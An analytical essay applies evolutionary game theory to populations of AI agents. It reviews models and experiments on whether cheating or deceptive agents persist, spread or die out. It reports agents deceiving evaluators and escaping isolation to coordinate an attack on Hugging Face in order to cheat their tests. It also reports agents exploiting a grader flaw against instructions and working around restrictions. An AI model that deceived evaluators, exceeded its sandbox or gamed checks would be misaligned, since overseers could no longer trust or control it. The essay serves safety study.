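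Suppose the odds of meeting a defector rise by 5% a day because agents revise their own prompts, and monthly retraining cuts those odds by three-quarters. If defectors start at 1%, they reach 4.2% by the end of the month, and retraining returns them to 1.1%. An auditor who always visited just after retraining would see what looked like a stable minority, but nothing holds defectors near 1%, because neither rate depends on how common they are. With slightly weaker retraining, their share would grow faster every month.

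Learning also makes it matter less that a strategy starts out rare. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mechanisms in a mathematical model: selection alone, selection among individuals that pass on what they have learned, and selection among individuals that also generate and test variants of themselves. Selection alone can spread a behaviour only from individuals that already have it. Even if the ratio of individuals with the behaviour to those without it doubles every round, the behaviour needs 20 rounds to reach half of the population from one in a million, and 30 from one in a billion. When individuals pass on what they have learned, the time no longer depends on how rare the behaviour was at first. Many agents may therefore discover a profitable way to cheat at about the same time, and the chance that a lone defector dies out would then protect cooperation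 much less.

Generating and testing variants speeds up adaptation further if learning is effective enough. But if the test rewards the wrong thing, more searching only leads agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. In the model, selection on real outcomes can eventually correct this, but it may be slow.

### Who decides which agents succeed

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would subject AI systems to natural selection and so favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, but they compare it to the domestication of animals, in which breeders choose which animals reproduce and can select docile ones. Competition for customers, however ruthless, may likewise favour obedient AI. The exception is AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human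 supervision, which Boudry and Friederich think could be very dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry still describes natural selection as a proven source of selfish creatures that works as well in software as in living things. He and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks about whether AI systems will undergo that kind of selection.

The comparison with domestication is most convincing for agents that harm the people who choose them. A user who discovers that an agent cheats him can switch to another. In a market, though, a defector cheats other people's agents and its own operator profits, so the operator has a reason to keep it, just as people have reasons to breed guard dogs as well as docile ones.

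Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI shows how human choice can fail to preserve helpful AIs even when people want them. An AI that helps humans gives up resources it could have used to reproduce. If its help benefits humanity in general, and humans support all AIs equally, selfish AIs get the same support without giving up those resources. Helpful AIs need humans to favor them, for example by restoring them first after a failure. But judging which AIs deserve support takes effort, and people who skip it still share the benefits, so selection can also eliminate the people who judge carefully.

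Penalties have a similar limit. Lo and Zhao find that if humans judge AIs imperfectly, a penalty has to be strong enough to discourage selfish behaviour but not so strong that AIs do better by pretending to comply or evading control than by complying. Helpful behaviour that restrictions established may also erode once the restrictions end.

Under the replicator equation, selection never reduces a losing strategy's share to zero, but an operator can delete every copy of an agent it controls within a day, however profitable the agent is. The strategy then survives only if somebody else keeps a copy of the agent or another agent arrives at the same strategy.

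### AIs that design their successors

AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation of AI. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a future in which each program designs its own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. This allocation is the program's fitness. The programs form a branching tree in which no line ever returns to an earlier design. The amount of a program in the next generation is

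parent's amount × parent's fitness × chance that the parent designs this program

Fitness may not rise over time, because a program may design successors worse than itself. Harris therefore adds the assumptions that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only reproduces itself. Under these assumptions, average fitness approaches the highest value that any design can reach, because once a good design appears, its locked copies preserve it.

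Harris then divides each program into two parts, one that determines its real capability and one that determines how it deceives human evaluators. The two parts evolve independently, and fitness is the sum of what each contributes. That sum reaches its maximum only if both contributions do, so selection maximises deception along with capability. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, the best deceptive programs have a fitness of 12 and the best honest ones 10. Starting from equal numbers of locked copies of each, the honest programs fall to about 1% after 25 generations.

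Here the deceivers take over. The model could hardly produce a stable minority of them, because a program's fitness does not depend on how common it is. If evaluators checked more carefully as deception spread, deception would add less to fitness, and honest and deceptive programs might coexist or cycle as in the inspection game. Harris leaves out such reactions, as well as communication and strategic behaviour among the AIs. Usefulness and deception might not evolve independently either, for example if a program that put more effort into deception had less left for useful work. The result concerns deception of human evaluators, so it applies to an agent that cheats other agents only if cheating also brings it more computing power.

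Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective results, such as performance on a well-defined task, rather than by human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the task, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people.

If fitness has no upper limit, bad designs may never disappear. A new program can be so successful that its offspring outnumber everything that came before, even if most of those offspring are failures. In one of Harris's examples, programs with zero fitness repeatedly make up nearly a 1 − η share of the population while average fitness grows without limit. These programs are common because new ones keep arriving, and resupplied defectors can be common for the same reason.

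### Partners and copies

Meetings in most online markets are far from random, because platforms rank sellers, buyers choose among them, and one owner's agents may deal mainly with each other. Suppose that in the donation game a share r of each agent's meetings are with partners that use the same strategy, and the rest are random. Cooperators then earn rb − c more than defectors, however common defectors are. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperators take over if r is above 20% and defectors take over if it is below. A platform's matching rule could determine which strategy takes over, even if no agent changes its behaviour.

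The assumption that agents vary independently is even more doubtful, since thousands of them may be copies of one model. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 5% chance of being a defector. If the chances are independent, the share of defectors will almost certainly be between 3% and 7%. Now suppose that the agents run on five equally popular models, each of which has a 5% chance of being a defector:

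| Share of agents that defect | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% or more | 2.3% |

The average share of defectors is still 5%, but the actual share can never be near it. In Chassang's farming game, if enforcers give away half of their beer, defectors take over when their share starts above one-third. This market has a 2.3% chance of starting above that threshold. With 1,000 independent agents, the chance is practically zero.

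A single dishonest model can make defectors the majority. If it runs 60% of the agents, most of the market defects, even if nineteen other models are honest. Its agents would also meet their own copies in 60% of random deals and cheat them too. This disadvantage of being common gives the developer a reason to make the agents recognise one another and cheat only outsiders.

### Two percent of agents or two percent of occasions

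Suppose 2% of deals in a market of 1,000 agents end in cheating. This could mean that 20 agents always defect and 980 never do, or that all 1,000 run on one model that defects at random in 2% of deals. The average harm is the same in both cases, but the remedies work differently.

Reputation works against the 20 fixed defectors but not against the single model, for the same reason that excluding agents after one broken deal fails against randomisers. A more lenient rule excludes hardly anyone, because all the agents have about equally good records. Reputation could help if it were tracked for the model instead of for each agent, but only if users had a better model to switch to.

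Removing 20 known defectors is also simple, and the market loses only 2% of its agents. Withdrawing the single model would close the market until somebody supplied a replacement.

Retraining can change a tendency that every agent shares, but the result depends on which runs the developer rewards. Suppose that a broken deal always earns an agent 5 and an honest one 3, and that each new version of the model repeats behaviours in proportion to what they earned. A defection rate of 2% then rises to 3.3% in the next version and passes 50% in the eighth. If the developer discards the broken deals it detects, it must detect more than 40% of them for the rate to fall.

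Even good detection may not be enough. Suppose the developer always detects nine-tenths of the broken deals but never the other tenth, because they involve a subtler trick. The next version defects on only 0.34% of occasions, but always using the subtler trick. By the fifth version, the rate is above 2% again.

Retraining the 980 honest agents would not affect the 20 fixed defectors, whose own developer may be happy with what they earn. Retraining could even increase defection. If a developer trained one new model on profitable runs from the whole market, those runs would include the defectors'. With the same earnings, every agent that used the new model would have a 3.3% tendency to defect, compared with the original fixed minority of 2% of agents.

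Selection might also favour a low rate of defection for a reason unrelated to how common defection is. In Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and individuals that choose the other leave no copies. All the copies of an AI model face the same conditions, so a model that always chooses one action dies out the first time that action fails. The model that grows fastest in the long run chooses each action as often as that action succeeds. If defecting were the successful action in 2% of generations, this model would defect 2% of the time. But if the wrong choice only halved the number of copies, a model that never defected would do best.

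Finally, the 2% might come from a condition that affects every copy at once. If each agent makes one deal an hour and the condition arises in one hour out of fifty, there is no cheating for 49 hours, and then 1,000 deals are broken in the next hour. Every agent has a perfect record until then, so reputation can't be used to predict the cheating.

### An idea that spread without copying the agents

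In July 2026, a harmful plan spread among AI agents within days. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The plan could spread without anyone copying or retraining an agent, because an agent could read about the attack and join it during the same run.

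The 700 attackers made up about 58% of the agents that exchanged messages. Among the 533 active when the attack took off, more than 90% joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never found the messages, so the attackers were at most a few percent of the total. These figures do not show a stable minority, because there is no sign that joining became less attractive as more agents joined. The attack wound down after many of the runs ended at once, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest. OpenAI later deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so an operator's decision, rather than selection, removed it.

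Payoffs do not explain the spread well either. METR found that agents joined because they expected the attack to help the group find ways to cheat on their tests and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. Agents can therefore cooperate closely while harming everyone else. METR relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand very long records and warns that it may have missed errors. The agents' motives are therefore less certain than the approximate numbers.

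In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on interactions between AI agents, published its interpretation of this and similar incidents in Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Anderson argues that misbehaviour may be highly correlated across copies. If one copy misbehaves in a certain situation, others are likely to do the same. Misbehaviour can also pass between agents through messages, or reach many at once through something in their shared environment. Testing a single agent would not show how a group develops. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, since a monitor that shares their weaknesses could fail at the same time.

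Anderson also cautions that it is unclear how strong the spread was. Agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them easier to persuade. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how many ordinary agents would have joined.

OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier message board, but agents later set up new ones. Anderson sees this as a form of selection, in which the most persistent groups survive such disruptions. According to METR, the agent that started the busiest board did not know that others had set one up about five hours earlier, which suggests that reinvention also played a part. Copies of a model can arrive at the same idea separately, so it may return even after an operator has erased every trace of it.

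Later models may eventually learn an idea that spreads through messages. Anderson expects records of the incident to enter future training data. One incident would probably have little effect, but repeated incidents could strengthen the tendency to form such groups with each generation of models.

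## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

A direct test of whether defectors can last as a minority would measure what defectors and cooperators earn at several frequencies. Few experiments on language-model agents allow this test. What they can show instead depends on what changes the mix of strategies:

- In an evolved population, strategies that earn more become more common, under the replicator equation or a similar rule.
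- In a fixed population, the researchers choose which agents take part, and no strategy spreads by earning more.
- In a copied population, agents adopt one another's methods or revise their own, for whatever reasons convince them.

Selection can keep the share of defectors steady only in an evolved population. Researchers can use a fixed population to measure how much harm a given number of defectors does and how the other agents respond, and a copied population to measure how fast defection spreads.

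### Programs that read each other

Agents usually can't see how a partner makes its decisions, but *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games where they can. Each agent writes a short program that plays on its behalf, and each program receives the other's code before play begins. An agent can therefore write a program that cooperates only with programs that look likely to cooperate back.

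All the agents ran on the model Kimi-K2 and had instructions to maximise their own score. Beyond that, the instructions differed:

- Cooperative agents had to cooperate wherever possible and avoid deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves.
- Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever it benefited them, including through the way they wrote their code.
- Payoff-seeking agents had no instructions about cooperation or deception.

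The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid that always holds one coin of each player's colour. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin and loses 2 points whenever the opponent collects a coin of the player's colour. A cooperator collects only coins of its own colour. Each pair of agents played ten matches. Between matches, each agent read its opponent's previous program and then rewrote its own.

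Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then measured each type's average payoff against every type, including its own, and put these payoffs into the replicator equation. This let them calculate each type's payoff at every frequency. No mixed group played, so the calculation leaves out anything that happens only in groups, such as gossip.

In the Coin Game, payoff-seekers took over from every starting mix. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so deceivers took over only if their starting share was above a threshold. Neither game had a stable mixture. The threshold is unknown because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner show the results in a diagram without giving the payoffs behind it.

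They suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are easy to write as programs, whereas the Coin Game requires reasoning about positions on a grid. Kimi-K2's training data probably also included descriptions of tit-for-tat. The deceptive agents were not pure defectors. They tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not earn much more than the agents they played against.

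An agent that can see its partner's code may still misunderstand it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also gave twelve models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when random strings replaced all the names in the code. Models did worse on programs that randomise, so an occasional defector may be harder to recognise from its code, as it is from its record.

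Deceivers can also write deliberately misleading code. In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move but look like a slightly improved version of a simple rule. The agent also planned to include a decoy function, but left it out of the program it submitted.

### Selection among strategies from four models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had newer models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and let selection act on them. The models were GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, another had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and the third disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation.

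Each population had twelve agents. Each agent had a fixed attitude and used a randomly chosen strategy with that attitude in each match of 1,000 rounds. Agents were then copied one at a time, as in the rule that Antal and Scheuring analysed, until every agent had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran each condition 500 times, starting with either equal numbers of the three attitudes or eight aggressive agents. In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

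With the direct prompt, aggressive agents took over in this share of runs:

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, with noise | 8 of 12, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 20% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 31% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 14% | 52% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |

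The rest of the runs ended with all agents cooperative or all neutral, and neutral agents mostly cooperate too. So for three of the four models, nearly every run that began with four aggressive agents and no noise ended in a cooperative population.

These simulations could not have produced a lasting minority, because each one stopped only when a single attitude was left. But Zúñiga Bolívar also published the average payoffs between aggressive and cooperative agents in games without noise, and these allow the direct test. In all twelve combinations of model and prompt, a rare aggressive agent earns less than the cooperative agents around it. In nine of them, a rare cooperative agent also earns more than the aggressive agents around it, so cooperative agents take over from any starting mix. The other three are threshold cases. The table compares them with one of the nine:

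| Model and prompt | Rare aggressive agent, and cooperative agents around it | Rare cooperative agent, and aggressive agents around it | Aggressive agents take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 1.89 and 2.98 | 1.89 and 1.00 | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, disguised | 1.80 and 2.57 | 0.99 and 1.29 | Above 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | 1.97 and 2.98 | 1.70 and 2.01 | Above 77% |
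| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten | 2.29 and 3.00 | 1.47 and 1.49 | Above 98% |

None of the twelve combinations gives a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. The length of the matches probably explains much of this. A defector earns 5 in the first round against a cooperator, but its partner then has 999 more rounds to retaliate. The result is therefore weak evidence about markets where agents deal with each other only once.

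The same payoffs can predict how often a single aggressive agent would take over, which Zúñiga Bolívar did not simulate. Counting neutral agents as cooperative ones, the copying rule gives these chances:

| Aggressive agents at the start | Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | Gemini 2.5 Flash, disguised | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 0.2% | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| 4 of 12 | 1.8% (simulated: 2%) | 22% (simulated: 24%) | 33% |
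| 8 of 12 | 13% (simulated: 12%) | 64% (simulated: 65%) | 67% |

The predictions are close to the simulated results where both exist. Selection protects both populations against a lone aggressive agent, but the protection is about 16 times as strong for the strategies Claude wrote.

This protection weakened in some cases when a model rewrote its strategies. With Claude's rewritten strategies, aggressive agents took over in 23% of runs that began with four of them, up from 2% with the originals. But rewriting also made the strategies more alike, reducing the gap in cooperation rates between cooperative and aggressive agents from 56 percentage points to 16. The smaller gap left less for selection to act on, and the aggressive agents that took over were much less aggressive than the original ones.

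Noise helped aggressive agents in all twelve combinations, probably because accidental defections set off retaliation between cooperative agents. Without the payoffs from noisy games, however, we cannot tell whether noise only weakens selection or makes a stable mixture possible.

The differences between models also have more than one possible cause. Each model turned its own strategies into code, so a weak result could reflect poor programming instead of poor strategy. The results come from one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt, and another set might have done better or worse.

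Model rankings do not seem to last. In 2024 Vallinder and Hughes selected among agents playing a donation game and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, the OpenAI model was the most cooperative of the four. He also cites a study by Willis and colleagues in which hundreds of agents evolved through cultural transmission and newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. It is unclear whether population size or the way strategies spread explains the difference.

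### One defector among cooperative models

In a fixed population, a model that normally defects may change its behaviour when its partners cooperate. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in groups of five agents. In each of 20 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally.

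Under the rules, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets 6.4 back, so it would earn 13.6 more by keeping them, whatever the others do. If agents joined groups at random and those that earned more were copied more often, defectors would take over, however few there were at the start. Seyedin and colleagues kept the same models in each group throughout, so this could not happen.

In groups made up of a single model, without messages or a manager, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed something in at least 96% of decisions. DeepSeek V3 did so in 64%, Grok 3 in 16% and Qwen Plus in none. Seyedin and colleagues then mixed the models and let them send public and private messages, still without a manager. Each mix played twice:

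| Group of five | Usual defectors | Decisions to contribute | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude agents and Qwen | Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |
| All models except Qwen | Grok | 99.5% | 18.2 |
| All models except Grok | Qwen | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| All models except Gemini | Qwen and Grok | 90.0% | 12.5 |
| All models except DeepSeek | Qwen and Grok | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| All models except GPT-4o | Qwen and Grok | 84.0% | 16.8 |
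| All models except Claude | Qwen and Grok | 80.5% | 12.9 |

In the group with four Claude agents, the 99.5% figure covers every agent, including Qwen. Two games of 20 rounds contain 200 decisions, so only one contribution was zero. Qwen must therefore have contributed in at least 39 of its 40 decisions, and given at least 17.5 tokens on average. Cooperation held because Qwen, the usual defector, stopped defecting, so no minority of defectors survived in this group.

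Messages explain part of the change. Groups made up only of Qwen agents contributed in 62% of decisions when they could send messages and in none when they could not. The rest may come from being grouped with Claude agents, which gave nearly everything they had.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group without a manager can contain one defector but not two. In every group with both Qwen and Grok, the two drifted toward contributing nothing by the last round. But the group without Grok had only one model that usually defects, and its result of 85.5% was no better than those of groups with two. The identity of the cooperators may therefore matter as much as the number of defectors. Each mix played only two games, so chance could also explain some of the differences.

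The results changed when Seyedin and colleagues made one agent a manager, with ten tokens per round to spend on punishing others. Each token spent took three tokens from the punished agent. When the groups with five different models elected a manager, agents contributed in 99–100% of decisions, including in groups with both Qwen and Grok.

This budget limits how many defectors punishment can deter. Cancelling a gain of 13.6 takes just over 4.5 tokens, so ten tokens can deter two full defectors but not three. If three or more agents defect together, at least one of them still gains by it. Once everyone contributes, however, the whole budget is available to punish whoever stops. This may be why groups made up only of Grok agents contributed in 100% of decisions under a manager, even though the manager could not have deterred four defectors at once.

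Punishment did less to make agents honest than to make them contribute. In groups of Qwen agents with a manager, contributions rose to 56–76% of decisions, but 13–33% of their messages promising a contribution were still false. An auditor who relied on these messages would have overestimated cooperation.

The results do not include what defectors and cooperators earned as the share of defectors varied. How much more defectors earn is easy to calculate from the rules when there is no manager, but otherwise it depends on whom the manager punishes.

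### One defector in a shared fishery

A defector can also stop profiting because the group's shared resource runs out. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) used GovSim, a simulation where agents share a resource such as a stock of fish. In each round, the agents discuss how much to take and then decide separately. The resource recovers if they take little and collapses if they take too much.

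Four agents played for up to 12 rounds. In some groups, one of them followed a plan for one of six kinds of uncooperative behaviour, including open greed, false promises, threats and panic buying. Another model wrote the plan in advance and adjusted it as the conversation developed. The resource lasted this long on average:

| Model | Four cooperative agents | One uncooperative agent in four |
|---|---|---|
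| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 rounds | 6.0 rounds |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 rounds | 5.2 rounds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 rounds | 3.5 rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 rounds | 2.0 rounds |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 rounds | 4.6 rounds |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 round | 1.0 round |

Cooperative groups were perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, although Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe cooperative groups in general that way. Groups of Mistral 7B agents exhausted the resource in the first round even though they contained no defector.

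The uncooperative behaviours also differed greatly in how much harm they did. Greedy agents and agents that rushed to take resources before others caused the fastest collapse. Agents that hid their intentions behind false promises let the resource last longer. The least harmful agents took too much only after another agent had broken the limit, which makes them closer to the retaliators in Maynard Smith and Price's models than to defectors.

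The harm to the group does not show whether defection pays. Kulshreshtha and colleagues give the average amount that the four agents collected, not the defector's own amount, but their measure of inequality allows a rough estimate. They use the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone gets the same. If one agent in four takes a share p and the others split the rest equally, the coefficient is p − 1/4. For GPT-4.1-mini it was 0.3, so the defector would have taken 55% of the total:

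| GPT-4.1-mini group | Defector collects | Each cooperator collects |
|---|---|---|
| Four cooperative agents | – | 120 |
| One uncooperative agent in four | about 105 | about 29 |

On this estimate, the defector collects far more than its partners but less than a cooperator in a group without defectors. Whether defection spreads then depends on whom agents copy. Agents that copy the most successful member of their own group copy the defector, but if agents copy successful agents across many groups and defectors are rare, most of the cooperators they see have collected 120, and defection declines.

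The estimate is uncertain because it combines all six behaviours and the results varied widely between runs. Greedy agents may have collected more than 120. The experiment tested uncooperative agents at only one frequency, 25%, so it does not show whether a second defector in the same group would do better or worse than the first. Running groups with two and three defectors and recording each agent's catch would provide most of the data needed for the direct test.

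### Agents that revise their own instructions

Unlike fixed defectors, the agents in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) could learn by rewriting their instructions after seeing how a negotiation went. Two agents competed for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent had information about its own abilities, costs and limitations, but the client saw only what the agents said. GPT-4o played the client and also checked the agents' claims against the facts.

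The six models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, were dishonest from the beginning. When each bidder made a single proposal and had no instructions about deception, 84% to 94% of sessions contained at least one false claim, depending on the model.

Revising their instructions made some agents more successful and more deceptive. Qwen3-Max agents with permission to deceive won 12% of contracts before the revision and 56% after it, while making more false claims. Ying and colleagues also tried guiding the revisions toward honesty. They found that honest strategies often failed in new scenarios, whereas deceptive ones carried over well.

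The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but its experiment does not test this. Each agent revised its instructions once, after one session, and there was no population of deceivers for a rare honest bidder to invade.

The structure of the contest also rules out a stable minority. Suppose that a deceptive bidder beats an equally able honest one with probability w, that two bidders of the same type each win half the time, and that winning is all that matters. A rare deceiver then wins w of its contests, while the honest bidders around it win half of theirs. A rare honest bidder wins 1 − w, while the deceivers around it win half. The deceivers' lead is the same in both cases:

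L = w − 1/2

If w is 60%, deceivers have a lead of 10 percentage points whether they make up 1% of bidders or 99%, so they take over. If w is 40%, they die out. Deceivers could settle at a low share only if w fell as they became more common, for example because clients grew more suspicious or checked more claims. The contest would then resemble the inspection game. The client in the experiment judged bids by the public statements alone, so it could not catch a lie by checking the facts.

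Measuring w would require matching honest and deceptive bidders of equal ability. Ying and colleagues' win rates for their baseline sessions do not measure w alone, because the bidders also differed in what they could offer.

### Cheating that spread through a shared library

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents that could copy one another's work. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had 71 mathematical problems to solve, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. They could post on a public board, send private messages and study every accepted solution in a shared library. They were told not to cheat and warned that any agent caught doing so would get no credit.

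In the first 57 minutes, the group solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the method spread through the library and later through messages. The remaining 34 problems were gone 27 minutes later. DeepMind's researchers sorted the agents by what they did:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Cheated without hesitation |
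| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the cheating |

The cheating stopped because there were no problems left, and by then most agents had not yet learned about the cheating. Of the 38 that had, 14 (37%) cheated. If the others had found out and cheated at the same rate, cheats would have made up more than a third of the group, so the 14% who did cheat should not be read as a stable minority.

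The payoffs also gave no sign of a balance between cheating and honesty. Each problem closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted solution, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. If the 14 cheats claimed all 34 remaining problems, each solved problems about 14 times as fast as the average agent had honestly. This comparison is rough, since the later problems were probably harder and the converts to cheating joined late. Because the agents shared one pool of problems, more cheats would mean fewer problems for each cheat, but honest agents would lose out in the same proportion, so a cheat's relative advantage would not shrink as cheating spread.

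The converts' reasons suggest that agents became more likely to copy cheating as it spread, a pattern called positive frequency dependence. Some agents saw others' false solutions enter the library and concluded that the threat of losing credit was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work after cheaters repeatedly claimed problems first. Every unpunished act of cheating strengthened both reasons.

Whistleblowers could have countered this if they had been able to lower the cheats' payoffs. They warned their peers, refused to continue and proposed repairs to the grader, but the payoffs did not fall because nobody was monitoring the complaints channel and the agents could not dispute a solution, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. DeepMind's researchers recommend giving agents ways to resolve disputes and to impose penalties that increase with repeated offences.

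Cutting off communication might have slowed the cheating, but The Next Web points out that it would also have hidden the evidence. The whistleblowers discovered the fraud by reading the same library through which it spread. Agents may also find other channels. Clark describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents allowed only to read the internet found a way to leave about 18,000 posts on a German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions.

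All 100 agents ran on the same model, yet some cheated and others protested. Copies of a model can therefore behave very differently when they have different information, work on different problems or, as here, start with different personas. This makes it harder to predict a group's behaviour from a test of one copy. It also means that the shares of agents that cheated or protested describe behaviour in one situation and may not reflect lasting types of agent. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but gives the shares for only one run.

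The case study did not vary the number of cheating agents or measure how their payoffs changed with their share of the group. A more direct test would vary how many agents knew the cheating method at the start, and would keep adding new problems so that runs did not end while most agents were still unaware of the method. Letting whistleblowers cancel false solutions in half of the runs would show whether their resistance eliminates cheating, keeps it rare or only delays its spread.
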